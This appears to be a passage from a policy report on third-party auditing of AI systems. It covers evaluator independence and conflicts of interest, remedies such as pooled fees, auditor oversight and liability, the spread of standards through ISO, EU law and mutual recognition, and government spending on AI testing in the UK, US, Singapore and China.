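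The incentives may be even worse in AI than in bond rating. A large rating agency can afford to lose one borrower, but an evaluator with five equally valuable clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Defaults also eventually show which bond ratings were too high, whereas an evaluator that approves a dangerous model may never be proved wrong, because most dangerous models will not cause a disaster.

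Even evaluators that don't charge a company need access to its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften what they say about the current one.

### The dispute over METR's independence

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, so it has no fees to lose by criticising them. Critics still doubt its independence, and their doubts matter more now that six of its staff work inside Anthropic.

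Much of the criticism concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the developers' staff. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

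Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR accepts free use of developers' models for research, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also recently received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the grant was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

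The financial complaint is the weaker one. Free model use can't pay salaries, and evaluators need it to do their work. A grant that has passed through two organisations is also much harder for Anthropic to withdraw than a fee. But under Anthropic's own stricter criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company operationally either. METR's team works with Anthropic's laptops, desks and internal tools, so it can hardly meet those criteria in full. A partial solution would be for donors to pay the normal price for METR's model use.

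METR's small size is a problem even if its staff are impartial. It has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. Hiring more evaluators quickly would be difficult because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI. More than 100 of them are technical staff at UK AISI.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. This is a good reason not to ban everyone who knows someone at Anthropic, but it doesn't justify letting people audit their own friends. METR could keep staff off work on any company that recently employed them or that employs their partner or a close friend. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm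 to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and would replace rumours with facts.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it, though it could still have dropped harsher findings in private.

### Which remedy fixes which failure?

A cooling-off period will not help if the real problem is that nobody checks the auditor's work. Most proposals deal with only one or two of the possible failures:

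| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies choose lenient auditors | Needs several qualified auditors |
| Pooled fees | A strict auditor loses income | Companies can leave a voluntary pool |
| Clearinghouse | Companies both choose and pay their auditors | Needs companies to join, and protection from politics |
| Supervisor of auditors | Nobody notices poor or dishonest audits | Companies may still choose and pay |
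| Accreditation | Auditors lack the necessary skills | Skilled auditors can still be lenient |
| Liability | Lenient auditors pay nothing for the harm | Someone has to discover and prove the fault |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors hope to work for the client | Makes a small field smaller |
| Legal protection for researchers | Companies can punish unwelcome tests | Gives no access to confidential systems |

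### Pooled fees and a clearinghouse

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, this would be between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies. A single $10 million contribution would cover most of the cost of the 20 yearly frontier audits, estimated earlier at just under $12 million in total.

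A voluntary fund could have the same problem as a single auditor, because several developers might threaten to leave together if its assessors were too strict. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, but that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money. A levy set by law would be safer because developers could not stop paying after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and large customers as other possible payers. They do not recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best, apart from a few studies such as the one in Gujarat.

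Among current American proposals, the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is the most similar to the Gujarat system. In a September 2026 memo, the Federation asks Congress to create a federal body that would accredit auditors, oversee their firms, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. Private firms would conduct the audits, partly because the Federation expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

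This combination would stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and a strict auditor would not lose its income. But the fees are opt-in, and a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to opt in. The government could change this by buying AI only from participating companies. The clearinghouse would also need protection from partisan influence, a concern raised in the memo, since an official who could choose the auditor could favour a friendly company. A public random draw among qualified auditors would make this much harder.

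### Checking the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise audit firms. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates firms and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, also wanted a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt one.

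Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. *Financial Assurance*, by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, includes oversight boards like the PCAOB among the ideas it drew from public comments on AI accountability.

A supervisor would raise c, the chance that a certifier's leniency is exposed. If it repeated a random fifth of all audits and recognised every case of leniency among them, c would rise from 2% to at least 20%. The loss needed to deter leniency would then fall from $2 million to $200,000 or less. A real supervisor would miss some cases, but even a 10% chance of exposure would reduce the required loss to $400,000. Random retests are probably the best first reform, because they can begin while companies still pay their auditors.

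Another approach from finance gives the industry a larger role. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, relies on industry participants to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, under the SEC's supervision. The Cato Institute (2026) sees real appeal in applying this approach to AI, where independent technical organisations would develop standards and accredited evaluators would test frontier models.

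The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* objects that an evaluation body funded by industry would resemble a credit rating agency paid by the issuers it rates. FINRA's board must have more public than industry members, but the public members' interests can change over time and move the board away from public priorities. The council also points out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Several specialised evaluators, each with only part of this information, would be less tempting targets.

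Accreditation helps exclude firms that don't know how to test a model. But certified auditors produced the false reports in Gujarat, so a certificate of competence should not count as evidence of independence. A listing on California's new register will be even weaker evidence.

### Lawsuits, new jobs and uninvited testers

Liability is meant to raise P, the certifier's loss if someone exposes it, but the record of the credit rating agencies is discouraging. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies then became more willing to make costly downgrades, and the agencies' behaviour stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

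The settlements concerned a different product, so the agencies may not have expected penalties for lenient ratings of ordinary loans. Liability for AI auditors would probably work better against clear misconduct, such as signing a report on tests that never took place, than against a generous judgement that is hard to prove wrong. An audit firm also could not pay for a disaster that cost many times what the firm is worth.

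Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods before auditors can join a company they have audited, and before that company's employees can join its auditor. In such a small field, a long ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who know where problems are likely to be. A ban on joining a recently audited company would have less of a downside and would deal directly with the temptation to please a future employer. Evaluators who come from a developer may still own its shares, which they often can't sell for some time. They should not work on audits of that company until they have sold them.

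These remedies all concern hired auditors. Outside researchers can also find problems, but some of their tests break a company's terms of use. For example, to test whether a developer notices a criminal who splits a harmful job across several accounts, a researcher has to open several accounts and act as the criminal would. A special research account would spoil the test. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for such good-faith work if researchers follow established good practice. Researchers could then publish without fear that the developer would sue them. They would still see only what an ordinary customer can see, so their work would add to confidential audits rather than replace them.

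### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a larger change called regulatory markets. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could recruit experts whom governments struggle to attract. Anthropic would be a customer in this market, and would benefit if the system led to lighter rules.

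Independent verification organisations (IVOs) apply a similar idea. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, describes a market in which IVOs would compete for AI companies' business. The companies would opt in to get a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

The main objection is that the regulators would compete to be lenient. If one demanded $5 million of safety work and another $1 million, most developers would choose the cheaper one, just as Gujarat's factories could choose their auditors. Hadfield and Clark's answer is for the government to supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any whose clients missed the required results, so a lenient regulator would lose all its business.

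This could work for the refund agent. Suppose the government allowed at most one wrongful payment per 1,000 refunds. It could check 10,000 random payments by each regulator's clients and expect no more than about ten wrongful ones. Within weeks, it could easily identify a regulator whose clients had made 50.

Supervising regulators of frontier developers in this way would be much harder. Suppose the government wanted each developer to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take 30,000 years of clean records from one developer, or 3,000 years from ten. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from them. It could keep this expertise by doing some of the retests itself, which UK AISI has the staff to do.

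The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This would happen if a licence from a lenient regulator also shielded a developer from lawsuits. Until governments can tell which regulators are lenient, licensed developers should remain fully liable for the harm their models cause.

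## How does an audit scheme become a global standard?

California can choose which auditors it recognises, but a bank in Tokyo has no obvious reason to trust them. Their methods could still spread to Tokyo in several ways. An international standards body might adopt them, or lawmakers in a large market might write them into law. Governments might agree to accept one another's certificates. If enough customers asked for the same test, suppliers everywhere would have to take it.

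### International standards and trade rules

National standards bodies propose ISO and IEC standards and vote on the text. A country that already has a working standard can offer it as the draft. Britain did this with its 1995 information security standard, BS 7799, which became the basis for ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

Companies are free to ignore an ISO standard, but the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* limits governments' freedom to do so. A government that regulates a product must base its rule on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. It can depart from the standard only where the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. A rule that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has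 to prove otherwise. Governments must also use international guides when they design conformity assessments, though with more exceptions.

Peru used this agreement in 2002 to win a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species common in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to be called sardines with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines", and the judges saw no good reason for the EU to depart from it. By the same logic, a country that made AI management systems compulsory would have to start from ISO/IEC 42001 or explain why it was unsuitable.

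The rule is weaker for AI than it was for fish. The agreement covers products, and WTO members have never settled whether software delivered over the internet is a product or a service. The agreement clearly covers AI inside a medical device, but it may not cover the refund agent, which the bank uses online. A different agreement covers governments' own purchasing requirements. Enforcement is also slow. Since the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, losing countries have been able to block rulings by appealing.

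### European standards that shift the burden of proof

The EU gives some standards a legal effect that an ISO standard lacks on its own. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn part of a law into technical requirements. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text. Commission officials attend their meetings but don't write it. If the Commission judges that the finished standard reflects the law accurately, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

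From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means that authorities who doubt the company's compliance have to disprove it. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method satisfies the law. Most companies will prefer the standard, so the people who write it strongly influence what compliance means in practice. The EU's Ombudsman has asked the European Commission how transparent and inclusive the drafting is.

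The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. It mainly covers one article of the act, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is too strong. The Commission has asked for standards in nine other areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it gained its legal effect on 14 October. That gives a supplier of loan-scoring software almost 14 months to apply it before the high-risk duties begin.

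Europe could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 instead, since an agreement with ISO lets CEN take over international standards in full. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but it says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management the act requires. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of the work already, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity with the act. International adoption therefore doesn't guarantee that a standard will count toward legal compliance in the largest markets.

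### When companies apply the strictest rule everywhere

A company in Seoul that sells loan software to European banks has to meet the EU's requirements, and it may then decide to meet them for all its customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the EU's law.

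The de facto effect depends on a comparison of costs. Let F be the yearly cost of maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world, k the extra cost of applying the EU rule to one customer outside the EU, and n the number of those customers. The company applies the rule everywhere if

F > k × n

If a second version costs $300,000 a year and the EU rule adds $4,000 per bank, the Korean company will use one version as long as it serves fewer than 75 banks outside the EU. Applying the rule to 50 of those banks would cost $200,000, less than a second version, but applying it to 100 would cost $400,000, so two versions would be cheaper.

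Whether a rule spreads also depends on its type. Once a developer has cleaned up its training data for Europe, using the same model elsewhere costs almost nothing extra, while training a second one could be very expensive. Rules about training should therefore spread easily. A rule that a person must review every refused loan is more likely to stay in Europe, because the company pays for each review and can easily skip the reviews in other countries.

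*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists further conditions, including that the EU's rule must be strict enough to satisfy other countries' laws and that regulation must not greatly reduce demand for the product. A company can also leave the market. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Bradford found the effect in areas such as data protection and environmental standards, but the AI Act is too recent for firm conclusions. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect, particularly at large American technology companies that sell high-risk systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited one. The cost comparison supports both views, since the outcome will differ from duty to duty.

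The de jure effect is partly a result of the de facto one. Companies that already bear the cost of complying with the EU's rules have a reason to lobby for similar rules at home, so that their local competitors bear it too. But Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that exporting the AI Act could undermine the EU's aim of spreading its values, because the act is modeled on product-safety law, which gives limited protection to fundamental rights.

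Even if the act's rules spread around the world, they may not create much work for auditors, because most makers of high-risk systems can assess their own systems.

### Three countries and one audit

Governments can also keep their own rules and accept one another's certificates, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Suppose three countries each require a $200,000 audit of any AI agent that handles payments. A supplier selling one such agent in all three would pay $200,000 under mutual recognition, instead of $600,000 for three separate audits.

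| Supplier's yearly profit before audits | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in each country | Buys three audits for $600,000 and keeps $2.4 million | Buys one audit for $200,000 and keeps $2.8 million |
| $500,000, $150,000 and $100,000 | Sells only in the first country and keeps $300,000 | Sells in all three and keeps $550,000 |

The large supplier saves $400,000. The small one gains less money, but customers in two more countries can now buy its agent. Auditors lose two-thirds of their income from the large supplier and gain nothing from the small one, so they have a reason to oppose recognition unless they expect to win clients abroad.

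The saving is smaller if the countries' requirements differ. If $120,000 of each audit is common to all three countries and $80,000 is specific to one, mutual recognition of the common part reduces the large supplier's bill from $600,000 to $360,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI standards, proposes shared, machine-readable descriptions of AI risk as a technical layer beneath different national laws. Such descriptions could enlarge the common part of each audit. The paper also warns that standards can become trade barriers if established companies gain control of them or tie them to their own software.

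Recognition also carries a safety risk. If auditors in the first country miss a serious fault 10% of the time and those in the third miss it 40% of the time, a careless supplier will go to the third, raising its chance of getting a faulty agent into the first country from 10% to 40%. This is the same problem as companies choosing lenient auditors, except that the strict country can't simply ban an auditor that another government supervises.

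The WTO agreement requires governments to accept foreign assessments "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to their own. Accreditation under international rules counts as evidence that an assessor is competent. The agreement encourages governments to negotiate recognition deals but does not require them to sign any.

Governments have begun to coordinate their tests of frontier AI without accepting each other's results. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and findings in a standard format so that readers can compare them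 (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration does not mention mutual recognition. Neither the United States nor China signed it, although most frontier developers are in those two countries.

### The Common Criteria

Computer security has had mutual recognition for more than 25 years. In the early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries had separate criteria for testing the security of products such as operating systems and firewalls. They merged these into the Common Criteria. In 1998, five countries agreed to accept one another's certificates, and in 1999 the Common Criteria became an ISO/IEC standard.

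A company that wants a certificate hires a licensed laboratory to check its product against a written list of security claims. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, and the other countries in the arrangement accept it. Levels from 1 to 7 indicate how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, not how secure the product is. The proposed AI Assurance Levels work in a similar way.

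CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists 28 countries in the Common Criteria (CC) recognition arrangement, including the United States, India, Japan and Turkey. A country can join without its own laboratories. According to its Digital Security Authority, Cyprus did so in July 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which means it accepts other members' certificates. A similar category for AI would let small countries benefit from audits they could not afford to organise themselves.

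However, BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* (BSI here is Germany's cyber-security agency, not the British standards institution) explains that countries in the arrangement recognise a more demanding certificate only up to a ceiling. Under the 2014 version, the ceiling is normally level 2, unless the laboratory used requirements that an international group of experts had written for that type of product. The previous version's ceiling was level 4. If a laboratory examines a product at level 5, other members can disregard the work above the ceiling.

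European countries have a separate arrangement among themselves, and the EU now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has had to write procedures for how the two systems coexist. China, which makes a large share of the world's electronics, does not appear on CCUF's list.

The ceiling on mutual recognition is probably the most useful lesson for AI. Countries accepted each other's basic checks but were much more cautious about the deep ones, on which their security depends. Other countries could therefore recognize limited audits of frontier developers (AAL-1) fairly soon. Recognition is less likely for audits that require access to training data, internal messages and model weights, since few governments would let a rival's auditor see these or take that auditor's conclusion on trust.

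Certification was also slow. Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, more than two and a half years after Microsoft released it. A supplier could replace the model behind an AI agent several times in that period. Mutual recognition would spare the supplier a separate audit in each country, but it would not remove the need to repeat the audit after each update.

### One private test, or one powerful customer

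A test designed by a private body can spread without any agreement between governments. If most developers publish their results on one public test, a new developer will want to publish its own so that buyers can compare it with the others. Each additional result makes the test more useful to buyers, who then ask for it more often. SOC 2 spread partly in this way. American accountants designed it, but software companies in many other countries now buy SOC 2 audits because their American customers ask for them.

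The test's owner gains the power to raise its prices, change the questions or refuse to test a competitor's product, and national standards bodies have no vote on these decisions. If a public authority eventually adopts the test, it could find that it has written one company's product into law.

Sometimes a few customers or suppliers are large enough to impose a standard by contract. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies jointly maintain a security standard for businesses that handle card data. Banks require it in their contracts with shops, so a shop in Nairobi and one in Lima may follow the same rules even if those rules aren't in either country's law. A cloud company that sells other firms' AI agents in its online store could also impose a standard by listing only certified agents.

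### Insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers helped to create Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the best-known product-testing organisations in the world. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected electrical installations that used alternating current, which was still new. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a small laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with $350 of equipment. The Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association supported it, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*.

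Merrill signed the first test report on 24 March 1894, and Brady's *129 Years* dates UL's first published standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903. According to Zippia's *UL company history timeline*, UL introduced a label service in 1905 for products that needed frequent inspection, and a mark in 1906 for products that had passed its tests. In 1912 the insurers' national association reported that the laboratory needed more space and had a new building almost ready (Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 49*).

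The insurers who covered fire losses could make UL's test results matter, because factory owners who wanted insurance had a reason to choose equipment that the insurers trusted. Manufacturers then needed the UL mark to sell to those owners. The government became involved much later, when the US workplace safety regulator began to keep a list of approved laboratories, which now includes UL and several others.

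The private sector did not settle on one set of rules by itself. By the end of the 19th century, the United States had several competing electrical standards, which confused manufacturers, electricians and insurers. A joint conference of the main organisations replaced them with a single national code in 1897.

UL's success was mainly in North America. European countries developed their own requirements for electrical products, largely around IEC standards, and a manufacturer with a UL mark still has to meet them to sell there. Support from insurers can make a test dominant in one market, but companies that sell in several may still need governments to agree.

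AI insurers would find it harder to copy Merrill. An engineer can overload a wire in a laboratory to see whether it catches fire, and every wire of the same design will behave much the same way for years. The refund agent, however, may behave differently after an update next week. UL's label service is the closest precedent, because its inspectors kept checking products after the first approval.

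### Why an early choice can last

Economists say old standards persist because changing alone is costly. Suppose 100 banks accept the same yearly audit of the refund agent. The audit costs the supplier $200,000, which adds $2,000 to each bank's bill. A new audit would cost the same but prevent another $5,000 of wrongful payments a year at each bank, so each would gain that amount if they all switched together.

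A bank that switched alone would have to pay the full $200,000 for the new audit, because the supplier would still need the old one for the other 99 banks. If 40 banks switched together, each would pay an extra $5,000 and break even, so at least 41 would have to switch before any of them gained. Because each would prefer to wait for the others to switch, the better audit could fail even though every bank would benefit from it.

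An established audit method is also hard to replace because auditors have trained staff in it, suppliers have organised their records around it, and lawyers have written its name into contracts. The economist Brian Arthur showed that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, small accidents early on can decide which one wins. Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which he argued survived because typists had already learned it. Critics have since pointed out that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak. An old standard may also survive because it is good enough, so its age alone does not prove that people are stuck with it.

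AI standards are at particular risk of entrenching mistakes because standards bodies have to choose methods early. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that mature, shared methods are still emerging. To save time, European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that some delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if national members had approved the draft at an earlier stage. Comments from that stage would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By then, companies may have built their procedures around a mistake.

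Buyers and governments can make switching easier by accepting both the old and the new certificate for a fixed period, or by setting a date for everyone to switch. The Common Criteria replaced older national schemes because the governments behind those schemes agreed to switch together. A group of 41 banks could do something similar with a clause in their contracts.

The tests will probably be easier to replace than the organisations that run them, because new models quickly make old tests too easy. AIUC-1, for example, keeps its name through every quarterly update, so a supplier whose customers ask for it has to follow whatever AIUC puts in the next version. The right to revise a popular scheme may therefore matter more than having written the first edition.

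## Does early investment bring influence over standards?

Several governments pay for AI testing partly because they hope to shape the rules that other countries adopt. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced a Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026, it said it aimed to give the UK "a distinct competitive advantage". The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now renamed CAISSI), must help to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "SI" means "super intelligence", which President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*.

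The hope is that early investment will pay for test tools and for training people to use them. Those people could then write a workable draft standard before anyone else does, and win posts on the committee that edits it. Other countries would adopt the draft because it is ready, and firms from the country that wrote it would win work because they know the method best.

Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a programme has an 80% chance of producing good tools, good tools have a 50% chance of leading to a draft that an international committee takes up, and such a draft has a 40% chance of wide adoption. The chance of success is then

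0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

At those odds, an £11 million programme pays for itself only if wide adoption would be worth about £69 million to the country.

A government can also gain less than it expects when other countries adopt its tools or rules. A Japanese law modelled on the EU's might require a bank in Tokyo to test its AI refund agent. The bank might use British software for the test and pay an American firm for the audit. Britain would have influenced the test method and the EU the legal duty, but the fee would go to the United States.

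### Money and the tools it pays for

Britain has the clearest success. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models. The bank could use it to send its refund agent 3,000 complaints, score the decisions and log every step. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and a companion library holds over 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The playbook describes the institute's other equipment, such as the isolated computers on which it runs agents that might misbehave.

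The institute can afford this work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British budget would then be roughly $80 million a year, and Inspect probably accounts for a small share of it.

It is too early to judge the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the British government announced in its September 2025 roadmap. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports that the new centre got £10.5 million. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the fund, so the centre may have taken about 95% of the money. One laboratory can build deeper expertise than a dozen start-ups with small grants, but an arrangement like this leaves little for outsiders with unusual ideas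 unless the centre passes on some of the money. The contract, set out in DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), requires the centre to speed up the creation of new test tools, research good performance measures, help companies validate their products and share knowledge with international partners. DSIT published the contract award in January 2026, so the centre has had less than a year for this work.

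The roadmap also promised a consortium to build an assurance profession, and the consortium started work in June 2026. Its tasks for the first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients, according to techUK, which leads its industry group. Foreign employers might copy the skills framework, but none of these documents would describe how to test an AI system.

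The American centre shows how quickly a testing body can weaken. NIST lists several pieces of work from the centre's more active months, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and guidance on the statistics of model tests. But in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports.

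The centre may get more money under a bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June, which would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which would exceed the British budget, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

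Private evaluators publish some of the test methods that the centre does not. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. An American test method can therefore spread even while the government's own centre is not publishing, though a company may care more about selling evaluations than about getting its method into a standard.

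| Programme | Began | Main output by December 2026 | Adoption abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Inspect and the Engineering Playbook | Evaluators and government institutes in several countries use Inspect |
| UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund | 2025 | Centre for AI Measurement | Too early to tell |
| Singapore's AI Verify programmes | 2022 | Free test tools, trials with companies, a proposed ISO standard | ISO members are discussing the proposal |
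| EU standards for the AI Act | 2023 | First standard, 15 months after the original deadline | Foreign makers of high-risk AI have a strong reason to follow it if they sell in the EU |
| US AI standards centre | 2023 | Model evaluations, guidance, an initiative on AI agents | Singapore maps its own framework to NIST's |
| China's security standard for generative AI | 2024 | Detailed tests for services offered to the Chinese public | Little sign of any |

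### Who writes the drafts?

Singapore has gone furthest in turning its own tools into a draft for an international standard. It released AI Verify, a free testing toolkit, in 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot, launched by Singapore in February 2025, that paired companies already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The organisers wanted to learn how to test real products, and the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists material for future standards among the intended results. Singapore opened a permanent version, which it calls a sandbox, in July 2025.

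On 20 April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard method for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia traces the proposal to AI Verify, to a later "starter kit" for testing applications, and to the sandbox. Singapore also hosted that week's meeting of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. According to InDiplomacy, more than 250 experts attended from over 35 countries, including the United States and China.

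Singapore's April 2026 proposal is good evidence that early work on tools can lead to a draft standard, but it doesn't yet show that the draft will succeed. ISO standards typically take about three years, and other members can rewrite the text at several stages. Comparing the proposal with the published standard will show much more about Singapore's influence than the proposal alone.

Committee posts depend on more than spending. The American standards institute, ANSI, has run the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee on AI since 2017, six years before the American government set up a testing centre. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about international standards and found that organisation mattered a great deal. European companies tended to hear about proposals earlier and to speak through a single national body, while American companies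 belonged to many rival standards organisations and often got involved late. These findings suggest that a government could gain more influence by paying a few engineers to attend every committee meeting than by funding another laboratory.

The American centre now wants to take part in standards work earlier. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and one of its aims is American leadership in international standards bodies, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, presents the initiative as a response to China in *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). Worry about a rival helps explain why both governments keep funding this work, though it isn't evidence that China's approach is working.

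### Why the European standards were late

The EU started early and had a legal deadline, yet its drafts came late. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably continue into 2026. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. A presentation published by the Council of the EU projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year, so some companies would have had to comply with the law before the standards were available.

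Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons. The standards bodies had few resources for a large and complicated job. Their committee was one of the biggest and most varied in memory, and it needed broad agreement. Parts of the AI Act also had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the experts could not simply adapt an ISO text.

In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can write faster, but relying on one weakens the argument for such a large committee, which was meant to give everyone affected a say. The first finished standard, EN 18286, came in July 2026, 38 months after the Commission's request.

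China moved much faster than Europe. Its cyber-security standards committee, TC260, issued security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and the government turned them into a national standard 14 months later. The 2024 document required companies to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and required their services to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. A research institute under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also runs safety benchmarks. The comparison with Europe is rough, because the Chinese standard covers one kind of product and EN 18286 covers a company's whole quality management, but a committee that does not need dozens of countries to agree can publish sooner.

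### Who adopts the results abroad?

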